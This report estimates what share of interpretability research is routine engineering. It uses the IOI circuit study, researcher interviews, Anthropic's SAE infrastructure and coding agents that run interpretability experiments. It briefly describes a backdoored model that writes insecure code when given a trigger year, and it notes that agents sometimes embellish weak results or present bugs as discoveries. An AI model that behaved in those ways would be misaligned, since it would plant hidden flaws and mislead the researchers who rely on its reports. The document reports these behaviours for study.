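# Routine engineering in interpretability research: how large a share it is and what automating it changes

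## What an interpretability project consists of

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. Its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, are set by an automatic training process rather than written by engineers. Anyone with a copy of a language model (a network that predicts the next piece of a text) can therefore inspect every number in it and still not know why it finished a sentence the way it did. Much of the interest in the field comes from AI safety, because a model can pass every test of its outputs and still contain a flaw that shows only under other conditions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that both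 examines the parts inside a network and intervenes on them, so that it can support claims about causes. They add that few people have tested whether understanding a model makes it safer.

Most of the field's tools work on activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations at one layer. If a probe can predict from layer 6 whether a word is a noun, that information is present at layer 6, but the probe alone cannot show whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. Probes could detect the trigger almost perfectly, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

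Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information a component carries. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes, the component was carrying information that differs between the inputs and affects the answer. Ablation, also called knockout, is a cruder test that replaces a component's activation with zeros or an average to see how the model performs without that component.

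A circuit is a small set of model components that together carry out one identifiable behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these components are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit are claiming to know which heads take part and what information each one moves.

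Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. SAEs can extract millions of features from a large model without human labels, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of these features may have no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

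### A test for routine work

All of these tools require a good deal of code, but a project's hours don't divide neatly into coding and thinking. Researchers sometimes write code to find out what their question is. Other tasks, such as checking a list of words against a rule by hand, require neither code nor scientific thought.

A more useful test is whether the goal and method of a piece of work are both settled before it starts. If they are, the work is routine research engineering, even if it is very hard. Writing analysis code, plotting and debugging usually qualify, as does running a sweep, which repeats the same experiment many times with different settings. A good programmer with no opinions about the science could do this work from brief written instructions. The rest is research judgement, which consists of choosing which hypotheses to test and deciding what the results show.

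### One circuit from start to finish

The best-documented circuit project is probably *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

They began by picking a behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the team says they chose this task because a short algorithm solves it, so their analysis looked likely to succeed. They call this "streetlight interpretability" and concede that the task is probably unrepresentative of the behaviours people most want to understand. Picking the task belongs under choosing hypotheses,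 and everything later in the project depended on it.

Next they built the prompts by writing 15 sentence templates and filling them at random with names from a list of 100 and with common places and objects. Every word they used is a single token, the unit of text that the model processes, so that prompts from the same template line up token by token. They also made a second set, ABC, from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. Filling templates is routine, but deciding what the second set should hold constant takes judgement, and the team at first got a closely related decision wrong.

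The model scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 IOI prompts. The team's main metric was the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives to the two names. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

The team then ran the model on both sets of prompts and cached the activations of every head. This step was entirely routine, and they had an open-source library to build on.

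The sweep used path patching, a targeted form of activation patching that the team had devised. The method first runs the model on an IOI prompt and its ABC twin and records the activations. It then reruns the IOI prompt with every head frozen at its recorded value except one, the sender, which gets its value from the ABC twin. It saves what would now reach a chosen receiver, such as the final scores or the input of a later head. Finally, it runs the IOI prompt with only the receiver changed and measures how far the logit difference falls. Because all the other heads stayed frozen, the fall measures only the sender's direct effect, excluding anything that travelled through a third head. With 144 heads and more than 200 pairs of prompts, one sweep takes over 57,000 short runs of the model. Inventing path patching was research because no settled method existed, but once the team had the method,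 running it over every head was routine.

A sweep produces a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads, coloured by effect, and drawing it is routine. In the first grid, most heads had little effect. Three heads in late layers pushed the output towards the right name, and two others pushed it away.

Debugging happens throughout this work. It is mostly routine, because the code should do what its author meant and programmers have known ways of finding where it doesn't. For example, an off-by-one error in a token position would mix the activations of different words in the averages.

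Forming an explanation was a different sort of work. The team saw that the three helpful heads attended mostly to the right name and guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to, which was a choice of hypothesis. To check it, they computed a copy score, and all three heads scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head. Computing the score is routine, but concluding from it that these are "name mover heads" means judging a result. To find what steers the name movers to the right name, the team ran the sweep again with the name movers as receivers. They found four "S-inhibition heads", which turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name. Another round led to the heads that detect the repetition. In each round, somebody had to decide where to aim the next sweep and which of a head's inputs to patch. The final circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its algorithm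 is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The team then ran ablation tests. With everything outside the circuit knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller, naive version of the circuit came even closer to the full model on this measure, although it was clearly less complete. So the team also tested whether the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads. Random removals produced small gaps, but a search for the worst case found removals that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. Running these tests is routine once the criteria exist. Deciding that an explanation is worth publishing even though it fails the hardest test is part of judging results, and reasonable people could have decided differently.

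"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a prediction. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when an extra sentence repeats the correct name. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4% with such a sentence, and a control sentence that repeated the other name produced no such rise. According to the companion post, one author found these adversarial examples after an hour of thought, though the team admits that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

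Writing up also involves both routine work, such as formatting figures, and judgement, such as deciding how much to claim. A comment under the companion post quotes the conference's programme chairs asking for a stronger discussion of limitations and for changes to overstated claims. One passage in the paper shows why faster engineering would be useful. Wang and colleagues list several further checks on the heads that detect repetition and say how they would do them, but explain that they left them out for lack of time. Those checks pass the test for routine work, and leaving them out made the evidence weaker.

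### Where the test is hard to apply

A bug can look like a finding. In an early version of the project, the team ablated heads by replacing their activations with the average over the IOI prompts. The heads that detect the repeated name then seemed to matter very little, which would have been a surprising result. But every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that a name was repeated, and the ablation removed almost nothing useful. Averaging over the ABC prompts avoids this problem.

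When the team knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which the team named backup name movers, took over the job. The same mistake could easily have produced that result. In both cases, a researcher removes an important part and hardly anything changes. Until the researcher works out which case it is, nobody can say whether the task is to repair the method or to explain the heads. Because the goal is still open, the diagnosis counts as judging results, while any repair that follows is routine.

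Choosing a metric is more clearly a matter of judgement, even though it may take only one line of code. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right, well below 99.3%. The prompts may differ, but the most likely reason is that the 99.3% figure compares only two names, and ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking it above every other word the model knows. Averages can also hide failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, plots the whole distribution of logit differences for about nine million prompts instead of the mean. A visible part of the distribution lies below zero, and the model does not do the task at all for the name Lisa.

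How well the circuit appears to explain the model's behavior also depends on the metric. A Redwood researcher later applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other prompts wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. In comments under the companion post, he reports that the circuit kept about 50% of the logit difference in one version and 22% in another, with very wide variation between prompts. Reusing an established metric counts as routine work under the test for routine work used here, but the results will miss whatever the metric fails to measure.

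Plots made to look for ideas are the hardest to classify. The method may be entirely settled, such as drawing the attention pattern of every head, but the goal is open because the researcher has no specific question to answer. The session as a whole therefore fails the test for routine work, though single plots within it can pass once the researcher has decided exactly what to draw. For this reason, it makes sense to classify the smallest piece of work that one person could hand to another. Drawing the plot is routine, but deciding what to draw and looking at the result are not. In practice, the same person often does all of this within five minutes and would struggle to say afterwards how the time was divided, so any estimate of how much of the work is routine is imprecise.

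### The steps loop

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than twenty papers, describes a messier process than the step-by-step account of the IOI project suggests. He divides a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, the researcher often has no hypothesis yet, and runs many quick experiments and plots the data in many ways simply to gain information. Understanding begins once there is a hypothesis precise enough to test. In distillation, the researcher turns the findings into a few claims, with evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

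Projects often return to an earlier stage. While testing a hypothesis, a researcher may find that it was badly posed or that an anomaly needs explaining, and go back to exploration. Writing up exposes gaps in the argument and missing experiments, which can send the project back to the understanding stage or earlier. Nanda presents this as his own experience, not as a measurement, but the IOI paper fits it well. The team found the backup name movers when they thought they had identified the circuit and checked whether they had missed any copies. They then reran the first sweep on the damaged model.

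Routine engineering therefore comes in short stretches between decisions throughout a project. In a follow-up post, *My Research Process*, Nanda argues that research needs many rounds of idea, experiment and result, that researchers cannot run these rounds in parallel, and that shortening them speeds researchers up enormously. He counts short rounds among the advantages of interpretability over other kinds of machine learning research.

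### From a notebook to a frontier model

Short rounds are easiest with small models. Work like the IOI project fits in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and plots and lets the researcher rerun any piece immediately. The outputs of all 144 heads for 1,000 prompts of 16 tokens come to about 150 million numbers, which take up well under a gigabyte.

Training an SAE on a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its day, is a different undertaking because of the scale. If a layer produces 8,000 numbers per token and the SAE trains on a billion tokens, that layer yields 8 trillion numbers, or 16 terabytes at two bytes each. Somebody has to extract them from a model that itself runs across many chips, store and shuffle them, and restart the job when a machine fails. This infrastructure probably takes most of the human hours in such a project, though this is an inference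 from these sizes. Nanda treats part of the delay as unavoidable and suggests ways around it, such as training on less data and adding checks that expose a failure early.

Only some of this infrastructure work is routine. Training SAEs is routine once a team has done it on a model of similar size, because the method is settled. Until then, engineers are still looking for a method, which is more like inventing path patching than applying it again. Unattended training time doesn't count as either kind of work, because no human is working.

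The IOI project is useful for showing the steps, but it is no longer typical. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on current models where they can measure whether the work helps. The IOI circuit is also now so well known that it makes a poor test of an AI system's research ability. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* prints a GPT-5 answer that lays out the main classes of heads, though the answer credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood.

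Coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little help, now do much of the work that meets the test for routine work. The benefit depends first on the routine share, p, which is the fraction of a project's human working hours spent on routine research engineering when no AI is used. How large is p in interpretability? When agents take over that work, how much sooner can a project finish before choosing hypotheses and judging results limit any further speedup?

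## How much of the work is routine engineering

No published study appears to have measured how interpretability researchers divide their working hours. Interpretability teams say that engineering takes up a lot of their time, but none seems to have released a time log or a count of its engineers and scientists. The closest survey, *From Insights to Actions* (2024), asked 138 people who work on natural language processing how interpretability research had affected the field. It did not ask how they spent their time, and 61% of them did not work on interpretability.

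Any estimate of p, the routine share, must therefore rest on indirect evidence. Most of that evidence comes from AI researchers who worked on other subjects, so it applies only roughly to interpretability. The main exception is a set of posts and job listings from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, about its own interpretability team.

### Work before coding agents

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reports one-hour interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers, carried out for the research institute Epoch AI. At the time, AI coding tools mostly suggested code for a person to check, so the interviewees were describing work done almost without AI. Four had helped develop large language models, and the other four worked on improving models after their main training, new architectures and algorithms, and interpretability. Owen does not say how many worked on each or link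 the quotations to fields, so readers can't tell which answers are about interpretability.

The participants described a loop much like the one in the IOI project, where a bug or an unexpected number can start a smaller loop inside the larger one. Owen's category "designing experiments" includes writing the first working version of the code, speeding up existing code, and debugging. "Running experiments" includes dividing jobs among machines and watching for failures. Most of this would count as routine under the test, but creating hypotheses and analysing results would not. Detailed planning is harder to classify. Participants disagreed about how formulaic it is, and an adviser sometimes hands a planned project to a student to carry out.

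Six of the eight participants stressed how much the choice of hypothesis matters, but their descriptions suggested that choosing one takes little time. All eight said that engineering and debugging take a lot of time. Owen warns that planning time is hard to measure because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading. A researcher who works out what to test while writing the test may well remember all of that time as coding. If that happens often, these accounts overstate the routine share. Seven participants also mentioned studying other people's work, and six mentioned communication. Those hours belong in the denominator of p, but people who are asked about coding can easily forget them.

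Owen's two accounts differ slightly on seniority. Owen writes in the full report that senior participants spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others, but in the shorter *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) that engineering stayed central to everyone's work even as they became more senior. Both can be true if a senior researcher's engineering hours shrink without disappearing. Because p describes a whole project, the hours that a manager hands to a junior colleague still count.

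### Why one researcher said 60% and another said days

Owen asked the participants how much time they would save if an AI agent could implement and run a well-defined experiment by itself. The example was replacing an existing model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, which takes less compute because each token draws on only some of the others, then briefly retraining and evaluating the model. Participant P4 said such an agent would automate 60% of their time. P8 said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". One to five days would be 2% to 8% of a three-month project with about 60 working days. Five participants broadly agreed with P4 and three with P8.

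Much of the gap comes from differences in their work. P4 had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of sparse attention from the literature, which is almost the example task done repeatedly. P8 described noticing something odd in a big model, reducing it to a very simple example, and taking that to a notebook. In work like P8's, few experiments are well defined when the coding starts, so an agent that needs a full specification would have little to do. P8 also saw writing the code as part of understanding the problem.

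P4 and P8 were also answering a narrower question than how large p is. P8 said that an agent would be far more useful if it could find bugs that raise no error message but make the results mathematically wrong. Finding such bugs is partly routine work and partly judging results, as with the faulty averages in the IOI project. P8's few days are therefore a lower limit on the routine work in P8's projects. P4's 60% may also be too low, because P4 kept a large spreadsheet of planned training jobs by hand, which is another kind of routine work.

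Another participant, P3, estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging. If coding took half of a project's time, debugging in this sense would take about 35% of the project.

P8's account sounds a lot like exploratory interpretability on a small model, while P4's sounds more like applying a known method many times. An interpretability project usually includes both kinds of work. In the IOI project, P4's account would fit the sweeps but not the invention of path patching.

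### Days and months at the keyboard

*What is it like doing AI safety work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the working lives of ten AI safety researchers. At least one of the interviews dates from early 2022, well before coding agents were useful for research. On days of empirical work, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two hours in conversation, so coding took up 67% to 75% of the day. On theory days, he split his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking.

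Ethan Perez said his projects took about a month of brainstorming, one to six months of implementation, and about a month of final experiments and writing up. Implementation therefore took between a third and three-quarters of a project's time. But during that phase he also decided what to run next and met his adviser every week to discuss directions, so even those months were not all routine. Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, spent about half his time in larger groups, such as project discussions and reading groups, which leaves less than half for coding of any kind.

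None of these people kept a log for the post, and its author notes that the ten are not a random sample. The accounts are still useful because they include the hours that Owen's questions about coding tend to leave out. For example, a researcher can spend three-quarters of a good day coding but only half of a whole project.

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies about research to make models more capable. The interviewees said that small experiments mostly take coding time, whereas large ones are limited mainly by computing power. Waiting for a long run to finish adds little to p.

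The same researchers warned that "bug" can mean several things. In a wide sense, it includes an experiment that somebody ran because they were confused about the question and recognised as pointless only after seeing the results. The time was lost to an error of judgement, so a time study that counted those weeks as debugging would overestimate p.

### When the model is large

*The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team moved its SAEs from a small transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model several orders of magnitude larger. The team's early papers had needed relatively little engineering, but by June 2024 the team expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks in the field.

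One of its two examples is shuffling. An SAE can learn false patterns from the original order of its activations, so the team shuffles them first. This was trivial while the data fitted on a single chip. When it no longer did, the engineers quickly wrote a solution in which many jobs each read the entire dataset and kept only their own part of the shuffled output. That took hours and later days, and at 100 terabytes it had become a major problem.

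The engineers then adapted a method from a blog post. Each job reads one slice of the data, shuffles it, and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first hundredth of the final order. Their contents still need to be shuffled together, but they are only a hundredth of the data. The engineers repeat the step until every piece fits in one machine's memory. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, three passes are enough for a petabyte, ten times as much data as the team had. Anthropic writes that the team stopped thinking about shuffling after that.

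Nearly all of this meets the test for routine work. Everyone knew what a shuffled dataset was, and Anthropic says the problem was neither novel nor cutting-edge. But it was hard and urgent, and it held up research.

The other example is less clear-cut. To let researchers inspect millions of features, the team's software searches 100 million tokens for the ones that activate each feature most strongly, along with a random sample of others that activate it. It then computes how the feature responds to the surrounding text. Each feature's examples are scattered across the dataset, so the engineers added a pass that groups the stored activations by feature before this computation. Deciding to show researchers weak activations as well as strong ones was a scientific choice, because the strongest examples alone can make a feature look more consistent than it is. Making the search run at that scale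 was engineering, though the engineers had to redesign it more than once before it worked well.

It's difficult to turn this into a percentage. The team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 18 were engineers. The post was also meant to recruit engineers, so Anthropic had a reason to stress how much engineering the work involved.

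Job titles don't show how much of the work is routine engineering, because researchers and engineers share tasks. According to Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* listing, every member of the team writes code, runs experiments and interprets results. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* listing specifies at least five years of building software and includes projects such as a pipeline for petabytes of activations, but the role also involves analysing experiments. An older version of the engineer listing describes superposition, the overlap of many concepts in the same neurons, as having turned from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge". If that was right, the routine share of the team's work rose without anyone changing jobs, because a method that had been in doubt became settled.

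Anthropic says that many research ideas fail, so its team doesn't build much infrastructure for an idea until early experiments succeed. Abandoned ideas therefore take mainly thought and quick prototypes, while ideas that work take months of engineering. Published large-model papers come from the ideas that worked, so estimating p from them alone would give too high a figure for the team's work as a whole.

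### Counting tasks, sessions and screen time

Newer sources offer counts, but none counts hours, which are needed to calculate p. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier AI company, in six categories. The name refers to O\*NET, a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's own entries for computer research scientists are too vague to help much here, but Epoch's are narrower. Its category for running things, for instance, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the service that customers use stable.

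Epoch's staff also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is occasionally convenient. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings quite subjective.

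A list like this cannot give p, because the number of tasks depends on how its compilers divide the work. Epoch split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times, and it made finer distinctions among tasks that call for taste. Tasks that need judgement may therefore make up a larger share of the list than of the hours worked. Suppose a project has ten tasks, six of them routine. If each routine task takes ten hours and each of the others takes two, routine work is 88% of the total hours. If the hours are reversed, it is 23%. Several of Epoch's tasks, such as serving customers, hardly arise in interpretability. The list would be much more informative if researchers recorded the hours they spend on each task.

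Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has far more data, covering about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified each transcript by the one activity that best described it. Writing new code made up 25% of sessions, fixing code 26%, and testing code or directing other agents 5%. Operating software, such as deploying it or running pipelines, made up 17%. Planning and exploring accounted for 14%, and data analysis and prose for 13%.

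The first four figures add up to 73%, but that total can't be read as the share of work that is routine. A five-minute fix and an all-day build each count as one session, and time away from the tool doesn't count at all. Most of the users are not AI researchers, let alone interpretability researchers. The mix also changed quickly between October and April, when the share of sessions spent fixing code fell from 33% to 19% and the share spent on data analysis and writing documents roughly doubled, to about 20%. Debugging by hand cannot have become that much easier in half a year. Better models and new habits among users are more likely causes, and because the session shares respond to those, they don't measure p.

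In an average session in the same study, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. This suggests that users divide work roughly as the definition of routine work does, keeping tasks with unsettled goals and handing over those with settled ones. The percentages count decisions rather than time, however, and a single decision about what to do can take a minute or a week.

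Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measuring how researchers spend their hours. Software on researchers' computers would classify what is on the screen, and a company would report the average share of time spent on each activity. The categories include writing and debugging code, running experiments, reading papers, meetings, instructing AI tools, and reviewing what those tools produce. They note that the software would miss thinking done away from the computer, that results from people with different skills or working on different problems are hard to combine, and that shares can shift just because a company changes its priorities. The share of routine engineering would also be hard to estimate because one category, analysing results and interpreting data, includes both drawing a plot and deciding what it means.

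That software does not exist yet, though Owen suggested screen recording in 2024. Some of its parts do exist. *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging* (Zhao, Gal and Krishnan, 2024) describes a system that records every piece of code a person runs in a notebook and when they run it. Zhao, Gal and Krishnan collected 97 such records from data scientists. The method would suit small-model interpretability well, since that work happens largely in notebooks, but the records would not show whether someone spent a 40-minute gap between two runs thinking about the problem or taking a break.

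The logs of coding agents can give only a rough estimate of how much work people did. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) examined 483 messages that people sent to agents during and after a competition. Simple rules sorted the messages by type, but a review of 49 of them, with help from a language model, changed the category of 30. The reviewers chose long and ambiguous messages, so the rules probably did better on the rest. The logs also left out much of the thinking and reading that people did elsewhere. The paper concludes that its labour estimates are too weak to show which phase of the work was more efficient.

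### Why p has to be measured without AI

Even a perfect time log from 2026 would give the wrong value for p if the researchers used coding agents. Suppose a project needs 100 human hours without AI, 60 of them routine and 40 spent on judgement, so p is 60%. If agents cut the routine part to 10 human hours, the project takes 50 hours and the log shows a routine share of 20%. That share is small because agents have already taken over most of the routine work, so mistaking it for p would lead someone to conclude that routine engineering had never mattered much.

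The original share can be recovered in principle. If the log shows a routine share of q, and agents have divided the human hours for routine work by s, then

p = sq / (1 − q + sq).

With q at 20% and s at 6, this gives 60% again. But s, the factor by which agents cut routine hours, is rarely known. The same log would give a p of 43% if s were 3 and 75% if s were 12.

Agents also change what work a project involves. Writing instructions for them and checking their output take hours that were not in the original 100. Researchers may run twenty experiments where they would once have run five, because the extra ones take so little effort. Chan and colleagues point out that survey respondents may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. For these reasons, interviews from 2022 and 2024 are better evidence about p than most of the 2026 data, although the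 newer data are better in almost every other respect.

### An estimate

The ranges in the table are this report's own estimates, and no study has confirmed them. Each is the product of two fractions. The first is the share of human hours spent on code, data and machines rather than on reading, meetings, planning and writing. The second is the share of those technical hours in which both the goal and the method are already settled.

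| Type of project | Technical share of all hours | Settled share of technical hours | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, mostly in a notebook | 50–65% | 60–80% | 30–50%, centred on 40% |
| Large model, with a known method | 70–85% | 70–90% | 50–75%, centred on 60% |

For small models, the technical share is below Turner's 67% to 75% because he was describing his coding days, not a whole project. It is within the range that Perez's timetable implies. The settled share is mostly a guess that allows for Nanda's exploration stage and projects like P8's. For large models, both shares are higher because of work like Anthropic's shuffling. The result is close to P4's 60%, but this is weak support because P4 may not have been talking about interpretability.

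Classifying exploratory code differently would change the small-model figure most. If every script counted as routine regardless of purpose, p would equal the whole technical share, 50% to 65%. If entire exploratory sessions counted as judgement, the settled share might be 40%, and p would then be 20% to 26%. The estimate falls between these two approaches by classifying the smallest piece of work that one person could hand to another.

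For large models, the team's experience with similar work matters more. The first group to train SAEs at a new scale may spend half of its technical hours finding out what works, which would lower p to between 35% and 43%. For a team that repeats the procedure on the next model, p could be at the top of the range or above it.

Ordinary software without any AI also lowers the routine share of the work. The IOI team had an open-source library for caching activations, and Anthropic built a tool called Garcon that lets researchers inspect the internals of large models from a notebook. Tools like these remove hours of routine work, so a project from 2020 probably had a higher routine share than a similar one from 2024.

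Better evidence would not take much effort to collect. A dozen interpretability researchers could work without agents for a few weeks and record whether the goal and method for each hour of work were settled when the hour began. They would be out of practice at coding by hand, which would raise p somewhat. Calendars, notebooks and code histories from projects finished before 2024 would avoid that problem, but they would include only the thinking that somebody wrote down.

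## What coding agents can already do in interpretability

The routine share limits how much work agents could take over, and how much they actually take over depends on how well they do it. Interpretability should suit them because an experiment needs only a computer, code and a copy of the model. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" for this reason, and because researchers can test a claimed cause by intervening on the model.

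*You and Your Research Agent* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the fullest account of daily use and covers several months of research with agents. It distinguishes developer agents, which build or repair software, from experimenter agents, which produce a finished experiment. A developer agent's code should be robust and easy to maintain, but for an experimenter agent, a valid and informative conclusion matters much more than the code.

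Most agents today are developer agents. Goodfire says this is because public code offers far more training data than records of good experiments do, and because more customers want software. The benchmarks that AI companies compete on also mostly test software tasks.

### A run from start to finish

In an early trial of Scribe, Goodfire's own experimenter agent, researchers set it to work on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. They supplied example code for loading an SAE, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and Evo 2 itself. They asked Scribe to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biological concepts, without naming any concepts, because Goodfire wanted to see how the agent would break down such an open-ended task.

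Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, which researchers also use for small-model projects. The first cells load the model and the data, which then stay in memory. Seer, a similar but later framework, has the researcher specify the setup beforehand, including the chip type, model and software packages. In one Seer tutorial, the setup also hides the model's real name, which would hint at the answer, so the agent sees only "model_0".

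The agent then sends a cell of code to the notebook's server. The cell might run a stretch of the genome through Evo 2 and record where each SAE feature activates. The server sends back the output, which can be text, an error message or an image. If there is an error, the agent corrects the cell and runs it again. Once it has a usable result, it writes the next cell, perhaps to compare a feature's active positions with the locations of known genes. When it considers the question answered, it draws a final figure in the same notebook.

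Scribe's figure for Evo 2 showed several features, including feature 2812, which activates on regions that contain ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, had already reported this feature in their paper on Evo 2. Scribe found it without a hint about what to look for.

General knowledge probably helped. Goodfire gives the example of Evo 2 behaving differently at the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in them, but an agent immediately recognises the three stop codons, which mark where a protein-coding sequence ends. But people had already chosen the model, the SAE and a very well-studied genome, which made a search much more likely to turn up something recognisable.

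Goodfire describes three other successes. Scribe located sets of neurons that GPT-2 uses to produce the digits of pi, and examined how redundantly the model stores those digits. In a vision model, Scribe found a direction in the weights that researchers could use to prune unwanted memorisation. It also steered Flux, an image generator, by taking the difference between the model's activations for smiling and frowning faces and adding it to new images. Scribe needed only a minimal description of the method to do this.

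These examples show that an agent can run an interpretability experiment and produce a figure of the results, but not how often it succeeds, because Goodfire chose them as illustrations and doesn't report how many runs failed. Agents also sometimes embellish a weak result or mistake a bug for a discovery, and a polished figure can hide either problem.

### Why the model should stay in memory

Goodfire's biggest practical lesson is to give the agent a live notebook. Most coding agents write a script and run it from the beginning, and everything the script loaded disappears from memory when it stops. A notebook has a kernel, a process that keeps running between cells, so every variable stays in memory.

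If loading a model and its data takes five minutes, and the agent makes six small mistakes before its analysis works, an agent using a script loads everything seven times, which takes 35 minutes. With a notebook, it loads everything once, in five minutes, and reruns only the faulty cell after each mistake. The extra half-hour requires no human labour if nobody is watching, but it lengthens the rounds of idea, experiment and result that Nanda wants researchers to shorten.

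The notebook also makes the work easier to check. Goodfire found that agents working with scripts kept creating new versions of a file instead of editing the existing one, with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", along with many image files. A notebook keeps each experiment in one file, which Scribe labels with the time and a short description. A researcher can also pause the agent after a few cells, discuss the results with it, and then let it continue.

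If the agent runs cells in a live notebook out of order or edits one without rerunning it, the results shown may depend on variables that the visible code no longer produces. Running the finished notebook from top to bottom catches this, but requires loading the model again.

Goodfire bases its advice on experience and doesn't give a measured comparison with scripts. The benefit is probably small for tiny models that load in seconds. Goodfire also released a version of its notebook tool with interpretability tasks, such as finding circuits and training probes, but warns that these are not formal benchmarks.

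### Explaining a circuit

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can explain a circuit that somebody has already located. In the IOI project, this would be the stage after the first sweep, when the team knew which heads mattered but not what they did.

Khan and colleagues' benchmark contains 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits come from an earlier benchmark, whose creators built small transformers by compiling short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. They then retrained them so that the weights looked more natural while each component kept its role. Khan and colleagues could therefore read the correct explanation of every component from the original program. They left out two IOI circuits because a model might have memorized the published answer, a problem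 that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* documents.

Their agent, HyVE, takes one component at a time. It writes code to observe the component, proposes a role for it, and intervenes on the model to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE makes another, up to a limit of three. It has five attempts at running code in each observation or testing stage. Each attempt starts a fresh process with the target model already supplied, so HyVE, unlike Scribe, keeps none of its own variables between attempts.

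In one task, a circuit with two components computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recorded the first component's output for four letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 units away from the others, which were within 0.07 of one another. HyVE proposed that this component detects "x". It then swapped in the output for a different letter, and the circuit's answer changed almost as much as if the letter itself had changed.

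The second component, an attention head, was harder to explain. It averages all earlier positions equally, but one agent described it as reading mainly from positions with an "x". One plan was to test the head by ablating it. Even if the code ran perfectly, that test could show that the head matters but not which of the two explanations is right.

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four models. They scored the share of code executions that raised no error separately from the quality of the explanations. Each component needed a description and one of five role labels, and each circuit needed a statement of its overall task. Two language models graded the descriptions and task statements, and the lower of the two grades counted.

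| Model | Code ran without error | Correct role label | Description quality (0–1) | Correct overall task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 62% | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The label scores make the agents look better than they are, because an agent that always gave the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored above 0.6 on them.

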